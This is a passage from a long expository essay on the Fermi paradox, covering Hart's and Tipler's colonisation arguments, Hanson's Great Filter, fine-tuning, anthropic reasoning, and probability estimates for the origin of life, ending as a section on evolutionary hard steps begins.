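# Great Filter hypotheses and fine-tuning in explanations of the Fermi paradox

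## The silent sky and the argument for a Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between arguments that another civilisation should have settled our galaxy long ago and the lack of any sign that one did. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars and is more than ten billion years old. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. Yet nobody from elsewhere lives on Earth, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary physics. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) trace the expectation of other civilisations to the number of places where life might start, since even a small chance at each site should yield many civilisations if there are enough sites.

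Some explanations of the Fermi paradox propose a Great Filter, a very improbable step somewhere between lifeless matter and a civilisation that expands visibly and lastingly through space. Others need no such step but require fine-tuning, meaning that they work only if some quantity, date or behaviour falls in a small part of its plausible range.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but the argument probably isn't his. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters that three of his lunch companions wrote in 1984. None of them recalled Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist. Herbert York remembered him concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve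 it. Gray found no printed use of "Fermi paradox" before 1977, two years after the astronomer Michael Hart published the argument it now refers to.

### Hart, Tipler and the time it takes to cross a galaxy

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If other civilisations had arisen, Hart argued, they would in time have developed space travel and settled the galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Most of the paper argues against other explanations for their absence, namely that interstellar travel is infeasible, that extraterrestrials chose not to come, that they have not had time to reach us, or that they came and left.

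Hart calculated how much fuel an interstellar ship would need. A ship at a tenth of light speed has kinetic energy equal to about 0.5% of the energy equivalent of its mass. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy equivalent of the hydrogen's mass. If the engine converts a third of the released energy into motion, and the ship also carries the fuel it needs to slow down, it must set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. That is a lot, but hardly prohibitive for a society with fusion rockets. To deal with the length of the voyage, Hart suggested suspended animation, longer lifespans, or ships that house several generations.

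Later writers took up the timing argument most. Suppose a civilisation sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, each colony does the same, and so on. The frontier then moves outward at nearly the speed of the ships. If they travel at a tenth of light speed, it crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If the pauses between voyages last as long as the voyages, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded up to two million years, about 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age. Other civilisations would also have had a head start. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) cites an estimate that the median rocky planet is about a billion years older than the Earth, which is about 500 times Hart's figure.

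Tipler, a mathematical physicist, replaced the colonists with machines. *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler 1980, the Catalan text of "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist") describes a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann machine, named after the mathematician who developed the theory of self-copying automata. On reaching a star, the probe mines asteroids or comets for material, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and sends them to the next stars. Tipler assumed a computer of roughly human intelligence but only the rockets of 1980, which might reach 90 kilometres a second with help from the gravity of Jupiter and the Sun. Each trip between stars then takes ten thousand years or more, and the probes fill the galaxy in about 300 million years. If they travel at a twentieth of light speed and need a century to copy themselves, they can fill it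 in four million years.

Much of this scheme's appeal is its low cost. The civilisation pays only for the first few probes, which Tipler estimated would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The probes would carry on even if the civilisation died out.

The astronomer Frank Drake had been thinking about the same question from the other end. His Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we might pick up at a given time:

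N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of planets suitable for life around each such star. The term f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life starts, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that take up radio communication, and L is the average lifetime of a communicating civilisation in years. In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of replies to Tipler from March 1982, the biologist Leonard Ornstein listed Drake's own values for the first six terms: 1, ½, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their product is one, so N equals L. If civilisations broadcast for ten thousand years, ten thousand of them exist at any time.

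Tipler used the absence of alien probes to estimate part of the Drake equation. He dropped the terms for star formation and lifetime, and the product of the rest is the chance that a given star system produces a communicating civilisation within about five billion years. About a hundred billion stars in the galaxy are old enough to have produced one, and no probes have come here from any of them, so the chance can be no more than about one in a hundred billion. A reader of Physics Today complained that this was circular. It isn't quite, because zero successes in a hundred billion trials does limit the chance of success to roughly one in a hundred billion. The argument's weakness is its assumption that every such civilisation would have sent probes here and that we would know.

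Drake challenged this in his letter to the magazine, writing that the weakness in such arguments was "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He guessed that a working probe would weigh hundreds of tons and that launching one at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. A slow probe would need less energy but might return nothing for 100,000 years. He doubted that anyone would pay for either, and expected civilisations to stay at home, live well and talk by radio. Tipler's scheme partly answers the objection about energy, since a slow first probe can build the fast ones out of another star's material. The objection about motives is harder to dismiss for any single civilisation, but it has to be true of all of them, and Hart had already argued that this was implausible.

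### Hanson's filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the problem the form in which most people now discuss it. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from a wider observation than Hart's, that life on Earth has kept spreading into whatever niches it could reach. Only a few members of one species need to try a new niche. Hanson therefore thought that our descendants had a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years, after which they would expand outward at close to the speed of light. Such a civilisation would put solar collectors around stars and take apart asteroids and perhaps even stars. We see nothing of the kind in the solar system, in nearby stars or in other galaxies. Hanson's single data point is that no civilisation in the part of the past universe that could have affected us has reached the explosive stage.

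He then listed the steps on the way there, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. An explosion of colonisation

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through each of the early steps, and none of these accounts makes the step look especially unlikely. Technological optimists have a plausible account of how humanity gets from its present state (step 8) to colonising space (step 9). If all these accounts were right, the universe ought to be full of visible colonisation. We see none, so at least one of the accounts must be wrong.

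This is why Hanson argued that the more optimistic we are about the past, the less optimistic we can be about the future. Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, write the constraint as a product of three numbers: the number of planets that could support life, the chance p that such a planet gets as far as present-day humanity, and the chance q that a civilisation at our stage goes on to become visible across the universe. The silence implies that this product is not very large. If there are 10^21 such planets, for example, and only one in 10^21 gets as far as we have, q can be anything. If one in a million does, there have been 10^15 civilisations like ours, and q has to be around one in 10^15 or less. Raising p by any factor lowers the upper limit on q by the same factor. A filter is called early if its main part lies before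 humanity's present stage, and late if it lies after. Verendel and Häggström found that how much this should worry us depends on the probabilities we start with.

Hanson also separated steps by how they can fail. A discrete step has one short chance to happen, such as the formation of suitable planets around a new star, and is described by its probability of success. A trial-and-error step can fail today and still succeed tomorrow, with about the same chance in each period, as when a rare new structure evolves through mutation and selection. It is described by its expected waiting time, and it is a hard step if that time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson (2020) later called the two kinds "try-once" and "try-try" in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*.

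In the rare cases where all the hard steps are completed in time, each takes about as long as the others, however difficult it was. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has limited time to pick a series of locks. The dates in the fossil record therefore cannot show which hard step was the hardest, but they can give some indication of how many there were. Hanson read the record as showing roughly seven to nine, spaced about 0.3 billion years apart.

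Hanson then calculated the chance of passing nine hard biological steps, plus a discrete step at the start (the right planet around the right star) and another at the end (humanity either succeeds or soon destroys itself). If each of the eleven steps lets through one case in a hundred, the chance of passing them all is (1/100)^11, or one in 10^22. He counted a billion trillion (10^21) stars in our past universe, which gives an expected 0.1 successes. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, use 10^22 stars and get one. With either count, an empty sky is about what one should expect.

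For the biological steps, Hanson translated "one in a hundred" into an average wait of thirty billion years, since such a step has about a 1% chance of happening in any given 0.3 billion years. This is a little loose, because the nine steps only have to finish in order within the planet's window of three billion years, not each within its own 0.3-billion-year slot. With average waits of thirty billion years, the chance of completing all nine in time is (3/30)^9 divided by 9!, or about 3 in 10^15. That is about three thousand times higher than Hanson's figure, the product of nine 1% chances. Average waits of about seventy billion years would restore his figure. The correction does little to weaken the argument, because nobody knows the waiting times even to within a factor of two.

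The sum does show how quickly unremarkable odds multiply, and how much filtering is needed. With only five steps, each would have to stop all but one case in 25,000. An obstacle that left just one civilisation per galaxy would still leave about ten billion in the universe Hanson was describing.

### Whether there is a silence to explain

Some astronomers think the discussion is premature. Gray points out that radio surveys have covered a small part of the usable spectrum and have typically looked at each position for only minutes, so an incomplete search "can not be used as evidence of complete absence". Participants at an astronomy symposium made a similar objection to Wilman and colleagues, saying that the search has barely begun, so there is no paradox and nothing for a filter to explain. The debate has had practical consequences, as when Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler by name in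 killing funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981.

Their reply is that the last step in Hanson's chain is a colonisation explosion, which we would notice without a radio telescope. This seems right for civilisations that expand. Hart's Fact A is an observation about the Earth, and it would hold even if no one had ever listened for a signal. Everything we know is compatible with a civilisation that stays at home and broadcasts on an unsearched frequency, but is much harder to reconcile with one that filled the galaxy a hundred million years ago and still controls it.

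Gray does not accept Fact A as decisive either. He notes that getting from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" requires assuming that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that they would hold those worlds for millions or billions of years. Two hundred years ago, one could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs. Tipler argued that visitors who arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life would have had no reason to hide, and that the asteroid belt should be full of their debris. But he allowed that a sufficiently advanced visitor could choose to stay undetected, and Hanson conceded that small colonies among the asteroids would be hard to spot. So the absence of settlement here is good evidence against thorough and lasting occupation of the galaxy, but much weaker evidence against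 a brief visit or a single quiet probe.

### How reliable a barrier must be

Suppose that N civilisations have reached our stage early enough, and close enough, for us to notice if they had expanded. (This N counts civilisations over the whole of history, unlike Drake's, which counts those existing at one time.) If each goes on to expand with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, which is approximately e^(−qN) for small q.

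With a million civilisations, even a 5% chance of silence requires qN to be no more than about 3, so q can be no more than about 3 in a million. A barrier that stops all but one civilisation in 100,000 would still let through an average of ten in a million, and the chance of silence would be about one in 22,000. Hart made the same point without the formula when he wrote that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves in nuclear war, but hardly every one of 10,000. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids such a disaster, and noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained.

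The formula applies only if civilisations succeed or fail independently, so it does not apply if a single fact about the world stops them all. If there is a 10% chance that no machine can survive a journey between stars, the probability of silence is at least 10%, whether there are a hundred civilisations or a trillion. Explanations based on politics or taste are still subject to the formula, unless something forces every society to the same politics or taste. However, researchers such as Hart can challenge physical explanations by calculating, for example, how much fuel the trip would need.

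### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Explanations that avoid a very improbable step usually have to pay for it somewhere else, and there are three common ways of paying.

For a galaxy to have only a handful of civilisations, the product of many very uncertain factors must fall in a narrow range. Kipping (2026) gives an example on a larger scale in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. He models self-spreading technology, such as Tipler's probes, as an infection that passes from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us. He concludes that such infections must start at a rate of no more than about 10^-20 per star per billion years to be compatible with our existence, and he compares this with the fine-tuned constants of physics. But a rate of zero would fit our existence just as well. The rate needs tuning only if one also assumes that such infections occasionally happen, because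 it must then be low but not too low.

A civilisation that would settle the galaxy but has not had time to reach us must have started within about the last two million years. If it was equally likely to start at any time in the galaxy's history, the chance of that is about one in 5,000. Tipler similarly calculated the chance that a probe would first reach the solar system within the last twenty years, and got about one in a billion.

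Some explanations of the silent sky assume that all civilisations behave alike. Hart's example was a people who prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. That preference might explain why the inhabitants of some planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but they would also have had to feel the same way in 599,000 BC and in every later millennium, as would the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair. Kipping reports that this mistake was later named the "monocultural fallacy". The formula e^(−qN) quantifies the problem, where q is the share of civilisations that may behave differently from the rest.

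An improbable early step is easier to defend than any of these, because it must be improbable enough to explain the silence, but there is no obvious problem if it is far more improbable than that. Odds of one planet in 10^22 would be enough, and so would one in 10^100, provided the universe beyond what we can see is large enough to contain a success somewhere.

### What our own existence can tell us

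There is no obvious penalty because of an observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers could arise. The fact that life started on Earth does not show that it starts easily, because even if life had started on only one planet in the universe, any observers there would also find that it had started on theirs.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and two rules recur throughout the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we give a hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of observers like us it implies.

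Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many planets in a galaxy are inhabited. Heads means one and tails means ten, and every inhabited planet has the same population. You wake up on an inhabited planet. Under SSA the odds stay even, because every observer lives on an inhabited planet whichever way the coin fell. Under SIA the probability of tails rises to 10/11, because tails would mean ten times as many observers who might be you. You then discover that your planet was the first to be inhabited. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but would be true for only one observer in ten if it landed tails. The probability of heads is now 10/11 under SSA, while under SIA the odds return to even. The two rules disagree both before and after the discovery, and further astronomical observations would not settle which is right.

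The same disagreement affects explanations of the Fermi paradox. Kipping argues that under SSA, our existence in an untouched region is weak evidence about how much of the universe others have taken over, so long as some observers exist in either case. SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations like ours, which is hard to reconcile with the silence unless something removes observers or keeps them from spreading. Someone who reasons by SIA therefore starts out strongly inclined to doubt a severe early filter and to expect a barrier that acts after civilisations reach our stage. Under SSA, the case for an early filter depends on biological evidence about how improbable the early steps were.

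## The origin of life as the improbable step

The first biological step on Hanson's list is abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry. If this step is improbable enough, that alone explains why we have found no signs of other civilisations.

The expected number of planets with life is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that life starts on each. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) assumes one habitable planet for every ten stars, which makes about 10^10 in the galaxy and 10^21 in the observable universe. We should expect to be alone in the galaxy if the chance per planet is well below one in 10^10, and alone in the observable universe if it is well below one in 10^21. Improbable later steps would raise these thresholds. If only one in a million planets with life produces a civilisation, the threshold for the observable universe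 is one in 10^15.

Nobody can show that very low estimates of the probability of life arising are too low. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) found in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that published estimates and models span about 100 orders of magnitude. They range from life arising in nearly every habitable environment to life being so improbable that we should not expect it anywhere in the observable universe.

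### What chance can assemble

The very low estimates come from combinatorics. Known life depends on long chain molecules whose units are in a particular order, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with length. Most of the calculations concern RNA, a relative of DNA with four kinds of unit, because RNA can both store a sequence and speed up reactions. According to the RNA world hypothesis, early life relied on RNA molecules that copied other RNA molecules. Natural selection could improve the copiers once copying with occasional errors began, but the first ones had to arise through chemistry and chance alone.

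Totani calculated how long a chain can form by chance. In the model, units attach to a growing chain one at a time, at random. By the time the supply of reactive units runs down, there is roughly one chain of length l for every l! single units, and the chance that it has a particular sequence is 1 in 4^l. Totani assumed that each habitable planet has 10^25 reactive units and a fresh cycle of reactions every year for 500 million years. On these assumptions, we can expect a given sequence to form once per star if it has 21 units, once per galaxy if it has 27, and once in the observable universe if it has 32.

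RNAs of fewer than 25 units are probably too short to copy themselves, since they show no specific function. Totani put the minimum for self-copying at 40 to 100 units. Forming a specified chain of 40 units by chance would take about 10^39 stars, and the observable universe has 10^22.

Totani's solution relies on cosmic inflation, the burst of very fast expansion that most cosmologists place at the beginning of the universe. If inflation lasted twice as long as needed to make the sky as uniform as it is, the universe contains about 10^100 stars, enough for a chain of 66 units to form by chance somewhere. Any observers who evolve there will see no sign of life elsewhere. The biologist Eugene Koonin had already gone further in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, arguing that if inflation produces infinitely many regions like ours, even the whole machinery for copying genes and making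 proteins could arise by chance in some of them.

The obvious objection is that molecules don't form by random draws from all the possibilities. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and that an ocean of such chains trying shapes at random would need far longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold within seconds because their energy falls as they approach the right shape. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion from this, because proteins fold easily as a result of evolution selecting sequences that do, and there was no evolution before life.

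The calculations also usually count too few sequences as successes, since many different sequences can do the same job. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (February 2026), Gianni, Kwok and colleagues started with about 10^13 random RNA sequences and repeatedly selected those that could join short pieces of RNA along a template. After 18 rounds and some trimming, they had QT45, an RNA copier with 45 units, compared with 150 to 300 in earlier ones. QT45 can make its own complementary strand and use that strand as a template to make another QT45.

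So far, the RNA molecule QT45 has made its complementary strand and new copies of itself only in separate reactions, in slightly alkaline ice, with yields of about 0.2% after 72 days. To get a new QT45, the team also had to supply one six-unit piece ready-made. About 94% of the units in the complementary strands were correct. In the team's model, fewer than 0.5% of a population copied this inaccurately would still work, compared with about 12% at the 97.4% accuracy of another RNA copier. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review from April 2026, describes such systems as still far from open-ended evolution.

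The combinatorial argument depends more on how common such molecules are than on how well this one works. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold into a QT45, so a quarter of a milligram of random 45-unit RNA should contain one working copy. There are about 10^27 sequences of that length, so a calculation that assumes that only one exact sequence works overstates the difficulty by a factor of about 10^11.

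Putting this new frequency into Totani's formula still gives about 10^39 stars. Most of the improbability comes from growing a chain of 45 units one at a time, not from the order of the units. That growth contributes a factor of 45!, or about 10^56. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether young planets had some better way of making long chains.

Totani was doubtful because experiments had conclusively produced chains of only about ten units, and other researchers could not reproduce reports of much longer ones. Short chains might join end to end, which would avoid the enormous factorial, but Totani thought they would be too dilute.

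Higgs (2026) is more hopeful in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, had put the chance of forming a working protein at one in 10^164. Higgs replies that life probably began with short RNAs rather than long proteins, and that experimenters routinely find working RNAs in random pools small enough to fit in a test tube. This is a good answer to the claim that working sequences are too rare, but it assumes a pool of well-formed chains. Higgs expects these chains to come from RNA strands that serve as templates for one another without enzymes, but acknowledges that nobody has yet kept such copying going over many generations.

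Life may also have needed luck after the first copier appeared. In *Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome*, Cleynen, Fox and Shirokikh (2026) propose twelve steps from a simple RNA copier to a primitive form of the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell. In their model, only two of the steps rely on chance, and natural selection drives the rest. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how much the odds depend on when selection starts.

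A laboratory route from simple chemicals to self-sustaining RNA copying would remove the main reason for believing in numbers like 10^39. We would still not know how often the same thing happens on planets, since chemists choose their ingredients and concentrations. Failure in the laboratory is weak evidence that life is rare, because chemists have tried only a few of the conditions that occur on a planet over hundreds of millions of years.

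### Life's early start

Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago, and signs of life appear within the next few hundred million years. If abiogenesis were very improbable, one might expect it to have taken longer.

However, intelligence may take a long time to evolve after life begins. Suppose it always takes about 3.7 billion years, and the Earth stays fit for complex life for another 0.9 billion. Then life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for intelligence to evolve here in time. Since planets where life started too late would never produce observers, we would find an early start in our own past even if early starts were very rare.

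Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left once we allow for this. They treated abiogenesis as a random event with a constant rate of λ per billion years on a suitable planet. Let a be the time from when the Earth became suitable to the first trace of life, and let b be the time within which life had to start for observers to exist by now. If life started within b, the chance that it had already started within a is

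(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If life starts on a planet at a constant rate λ, the probability that it starts within time a, given that it starts within a longer time b, is close to 1 when λ is large. As λ approaches zero, this probability falls towards a/b, because a single lucky start within b is equally likely to come at any time in that period. An early start can therefore favour a high rate over a tiny one by a factor of at most b/a.

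In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life appeared within 0.2 billion years and could have appeared at any time in the first 3 billion, so the factor is 15. In a conservative case, life took up to 0.8 billion years and evolution needed 3.1 billion more to produce us, which leaves a window of only 0.9 billion years. The factor is then 1.1, so the early start provides almost no evidence.

The conclusion also depends on one's prior beliefs. Spiegel and Turner preferred a log-uniform prior, which gives each factor of ten in the rate the same probability. If the rate can range from 10^-22 to 10^3 per billion years, the prior probability that it is below 10^-11, or roughly one origin per galaxy, is 44%. With the optimistic dates, the formula reduces this to about 18%, a substantial change that still leaves an empty galaxy quite possible.

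Brewer (2008) had reached much the same view in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had found that life could hardly be rare, but it implicitly treated every probability of abiogenesis between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That assumption implies 99% confidence, before looking at any evidence, that the probability is above 1%.

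### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as unknown and compared a world where abiogenesis is fast with one where it is very slow.

Let T be the time for which the Earth can support complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and t the time from the first liquid water to the first evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both slow to arise, every pair of waiting times that fits within T is equally likely. If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, this applies only to the waiting time for intelligence. Comparing how often each case would produce the Earth's dates gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of fast abiogenesis. The odds rise if intelligence evolves more quickly, so T/(2t) is a minimum within this model. The formula holds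 for t below about 0.9 billion years, and the odds differ only slightly from it just above that.

The odds depend heavily on which evidence of early life one accepts:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
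| Date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a new date for the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the organism or population from which all known life descends. Moody and colleagues (2024) dated LUCA to 4.2 billion years ago by comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived, using fossils and isotopes to calibrate the rate of change. With this date, Kipping's odds that life starts quickly rather than slowly on Earth-like planets exceeded 10 to 1 for the first time, a threshold statisticians often call "strong evidence". The odds stay at 10 to 1 or more however long the Earth remains habitable, and even if a forgotten civilisation arose 535 million years ago.

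Kipping's odds are less secure against doubts about LUCA. The 95% range for its age extends down to 4.09 billion years, which would make the odds 8.4 to 1. LUCA also seems to have been surprisingly advanced. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), it already had an early immune system and lived among other microbes. Either chemistry produced a fairly modern microbe in about 200 million years, or the date is too old. Kipping accepts that the date may not stand up to scrutiny.

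The formula also assumes that a single slow process separates the origin of life from intelligence. Hanson supposed several hard steps, each of which would need its share of the available time, and this would make an early start less surprising. If there were four hard steps after abiogenesis, then by the same reasoning the 2 in the formula becomes a 5, and the odds drop from 13:1 to about 5:1.

Odds of 13 to 1 in favor of rapid abiogenesis are not enough to overcome a strong prior belief that it is very slow. If Totani's calculation had convinced someone at 1,000 to 1 that abiogenesis is very slow, they should still believe it at 77 to 1. The 13 to 1 figure also applies only to planets like the early Earth, which Kipping notes may be very rare.

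In the 2020 paper, Kipping also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. This is only weak evidence, but it fits a filter after the origin of life.

### Whether the existence of life is evidence

So far, only the timing of life's origin has counted as evidence of how easily life starts. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we can't infer this from the mere existence of life on Earth, because observers can only find themselves where life has started (an observation selection effect). Whitmire disputes this argument in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025).

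Whitmire argues that the typical time for life to start is probably either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The first depends on chemistry and the second mainly on the planet's star, so there is no reason for them to be similar. For comparison, only 38 of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of a year. If life's typical starting time is much shorter than the habitable period, nearly every Earth-like planet gets life, and if it is much longer, fewer than one in ten do.

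Whitmire then treats life on Earth as what philosophers call old evidence, something we knew before we considered the hypothesis. Three heads in a row are evidence about a coin even if we already know the result. We should ask how probable they were before anyone tossed the coin. Whitmire likewise asks how probable life on Earth was before it began. That probability is close to 1 if abiogenesis is easy and below 1/10 if it is hard. With equal prior probabilities, the probability that abiogenesis is easy is then above 91%.

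Whitmire is right that evidence we already have can still support a hypothesis. But before life began, the Earth was one young planet among many, and we are studying it only because life did begin here. Similarly, if a lottery surveys only its winners, none of them can conclude from having won that winning is likely, even though each held an ordinary ticket before the draw.

Whitmire's best reply is an analogy with conception. If you know nothing else about your parents, your existence makes it more likely that they were not using contraception. This seems right, but it depends on counting one particular person's existence as evidence. That is close to the self-indication assumption, which Whitmire mentions as a possible further argument for easy abiogenesis.

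In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) apply such reasoning to an imaginary prisoner, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and never seen the sky, although they don't discuss Whitmire. If Alice counts only the fact that a person with exactly her memories exists, and starts with a log-uniform prior, she ends up 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think this can't be right, and have Alice also treat herself as a random pick from all observers. More observers make it more likely that Alice exists, but less likely by the same factor that she is the one picked. These effects cancel out, leaving only the probability that at least one observer exists. Her existence then rules out a chance of life starting only if it is so small that the universe would probably have no observers.

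Whitmire's figure of 91% also understates how far the argument goes. If "hard" means a chance of one in 10^21, then by the same calculation the existence of life on Earth favours easy abiogenesis by about 10^21 to 1, and hardly any laboratory result or telescope observation could overturn that conclusion. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts that life on Earth is informative but adds that little follows from a single case. Anyone who reasons by the self-sampling assumption is safer relying on the timing alone, though Brewer and colleagues conclude that even the timing does not rule out very rare life.

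### Looking for a second origin

Most of this argument would not apply to a second, independent origin of life, because our existence does not depend on one. If the rate were 10^-11 per billion years, the chance of life also starting on Mars during a suitable period of 500 million years would be about five in a trillion. Spiegel and Turner point out that a single discovery would therefore make very low rates far less plausible. The improbable step would then be more likely to come later. Totani adds that such a discovery would imply an unknown process that makes long chains much faster than random assembly does.

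Biologists might even find evidence of a second origin of life on Earth. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), but biologists usually look for microbes with methods designed for familiar genes, which could miss very different organisms. Finding none would be weak evidence that life began only once, since established life might have eaten or displaced any that arose later.

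On Mars, the main difficulty is that life may have moved between planets. Impacts have thrown pieces of Mars to Earth, and living microbes might have made the trip in either direction. To rule this out, biologists would look for features that chemistry does not dictate. If Martian organisms had the same genetic code as we do, they would almost certainly be related to us. If they used a different molecule for their genes, or amino acids of the opposite handedness, a separate origin would be much more likely. Fossils and mineral traces usually preserve none of these features, so an ancient Martian rock could show that life existed there without showing that it began there.

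Transfer also affects the argument from life's early start. If life began on Mars and then came here, Kipping gets odds of 9 to 1 or 10.5 to 1, depending on how long the Earth stays habitable. Kipping finds a natural arrival from another star implausible. Interstellar objects hit the Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all of them would have to carry life for one to have seeded the Earth in time. This estimate is based on objects like 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object astronomers detected. Smaller fragments must arrive more often, but they would give microbes less protection from radiation.

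The best candidate for evidence of life on Mars is a rock core that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in July 2024 from a mudstone nicknamed Cheyava Falls. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide, minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. In September 2025 the rover's science team described these features as a potential biosignature, but noted that reactions not involving life might also explain them. Laboratories on Earth could test this much better than the rover can, but the core is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress withdrew support from NASA's existing plan to bring it to Earth.

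Transfer is less of a worry on the icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn, which are farther away and have oceans sealed under ice. The Cassini spacecraft found hydrogen in the plume of Saturn's moon Enceladus, which could feed microbes but is not a sign of them. NASA's Europa Clipper, due at Jupiter in 2030, will study whether Europa is habitable rather than search for life directly.

The best-known claim of evidence for life beyond the solar system concerns K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away that is larger than the Earth and smaller than Neptune. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth, most dimethyl sulphide comes from marine microbes. The signal reached three sigma, short of the five sigma scientists usually want for a discovery, and other groups that reanalysed the data found no convincing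 evidence of either gas. Chemists have also made dimethyl sulphide in the laboratory without living organisms. In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues still described the Earth as the only confirmed example of life.

### What finding nothing would show

Suppose a telescope examines n suitable planets and has probability d of recognising life on an inhabited one. As with silent civilisations, if a fraction f of the planets are inhabited, the chance of finding no life is (1 − fd)^n, which stays above 5% only if f is below about 3/(nd). Thirty planets without a detection would limit the inhabited fraction to about 10%, and three hundred would limit it to 1%, if the telescope never misses life. If it misses half the inhabited planets, astronomers need to examine twice as many planets to reach the same limits. A survey that looked only for oxygen would have missed life on the early Earth, which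 had microbes for more than a billion years before its air contained much oxygen.

No survey of this kind could show that abiogenesis is rare enough to explain an empty galaxy. Setting an upper limit of one in 10^10 would require surveying 30 billion planets, three times Totani's estimate for the galaxy. A positive result could also be false. If nonbiological chemistry produces the same signal on one planet in a hundred, a survey of a hundred lifeless planets should produce one false detection, and the rarer we think life is, the more likely any given detection is to be false.

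A short run of lifeless planets could still reverse Kipping's conclusion. If fast abiogenesis means that at least half of all planets like the early Earth get life, the chance of finding six in a row without it is at most 1 in 64. If life is very rare, that chance is close to 1. Six lifeless planets would therefore change the odds from 13 to 1 in favour of fast abiogenesis to about 5 to 1 against. Astronomers would first have to establish that all six had been like the early Earth and that none had life the telescope could not see.

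## A chain of improbable steps in evolution

Even if life starts easily, intelligence may not follow. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) argued that at least one step on the way to civilisation was very improbable, mainly by comparing two lengths of time. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total. These times differ by a factor of only two or three, although the first depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity, which are unrelated.

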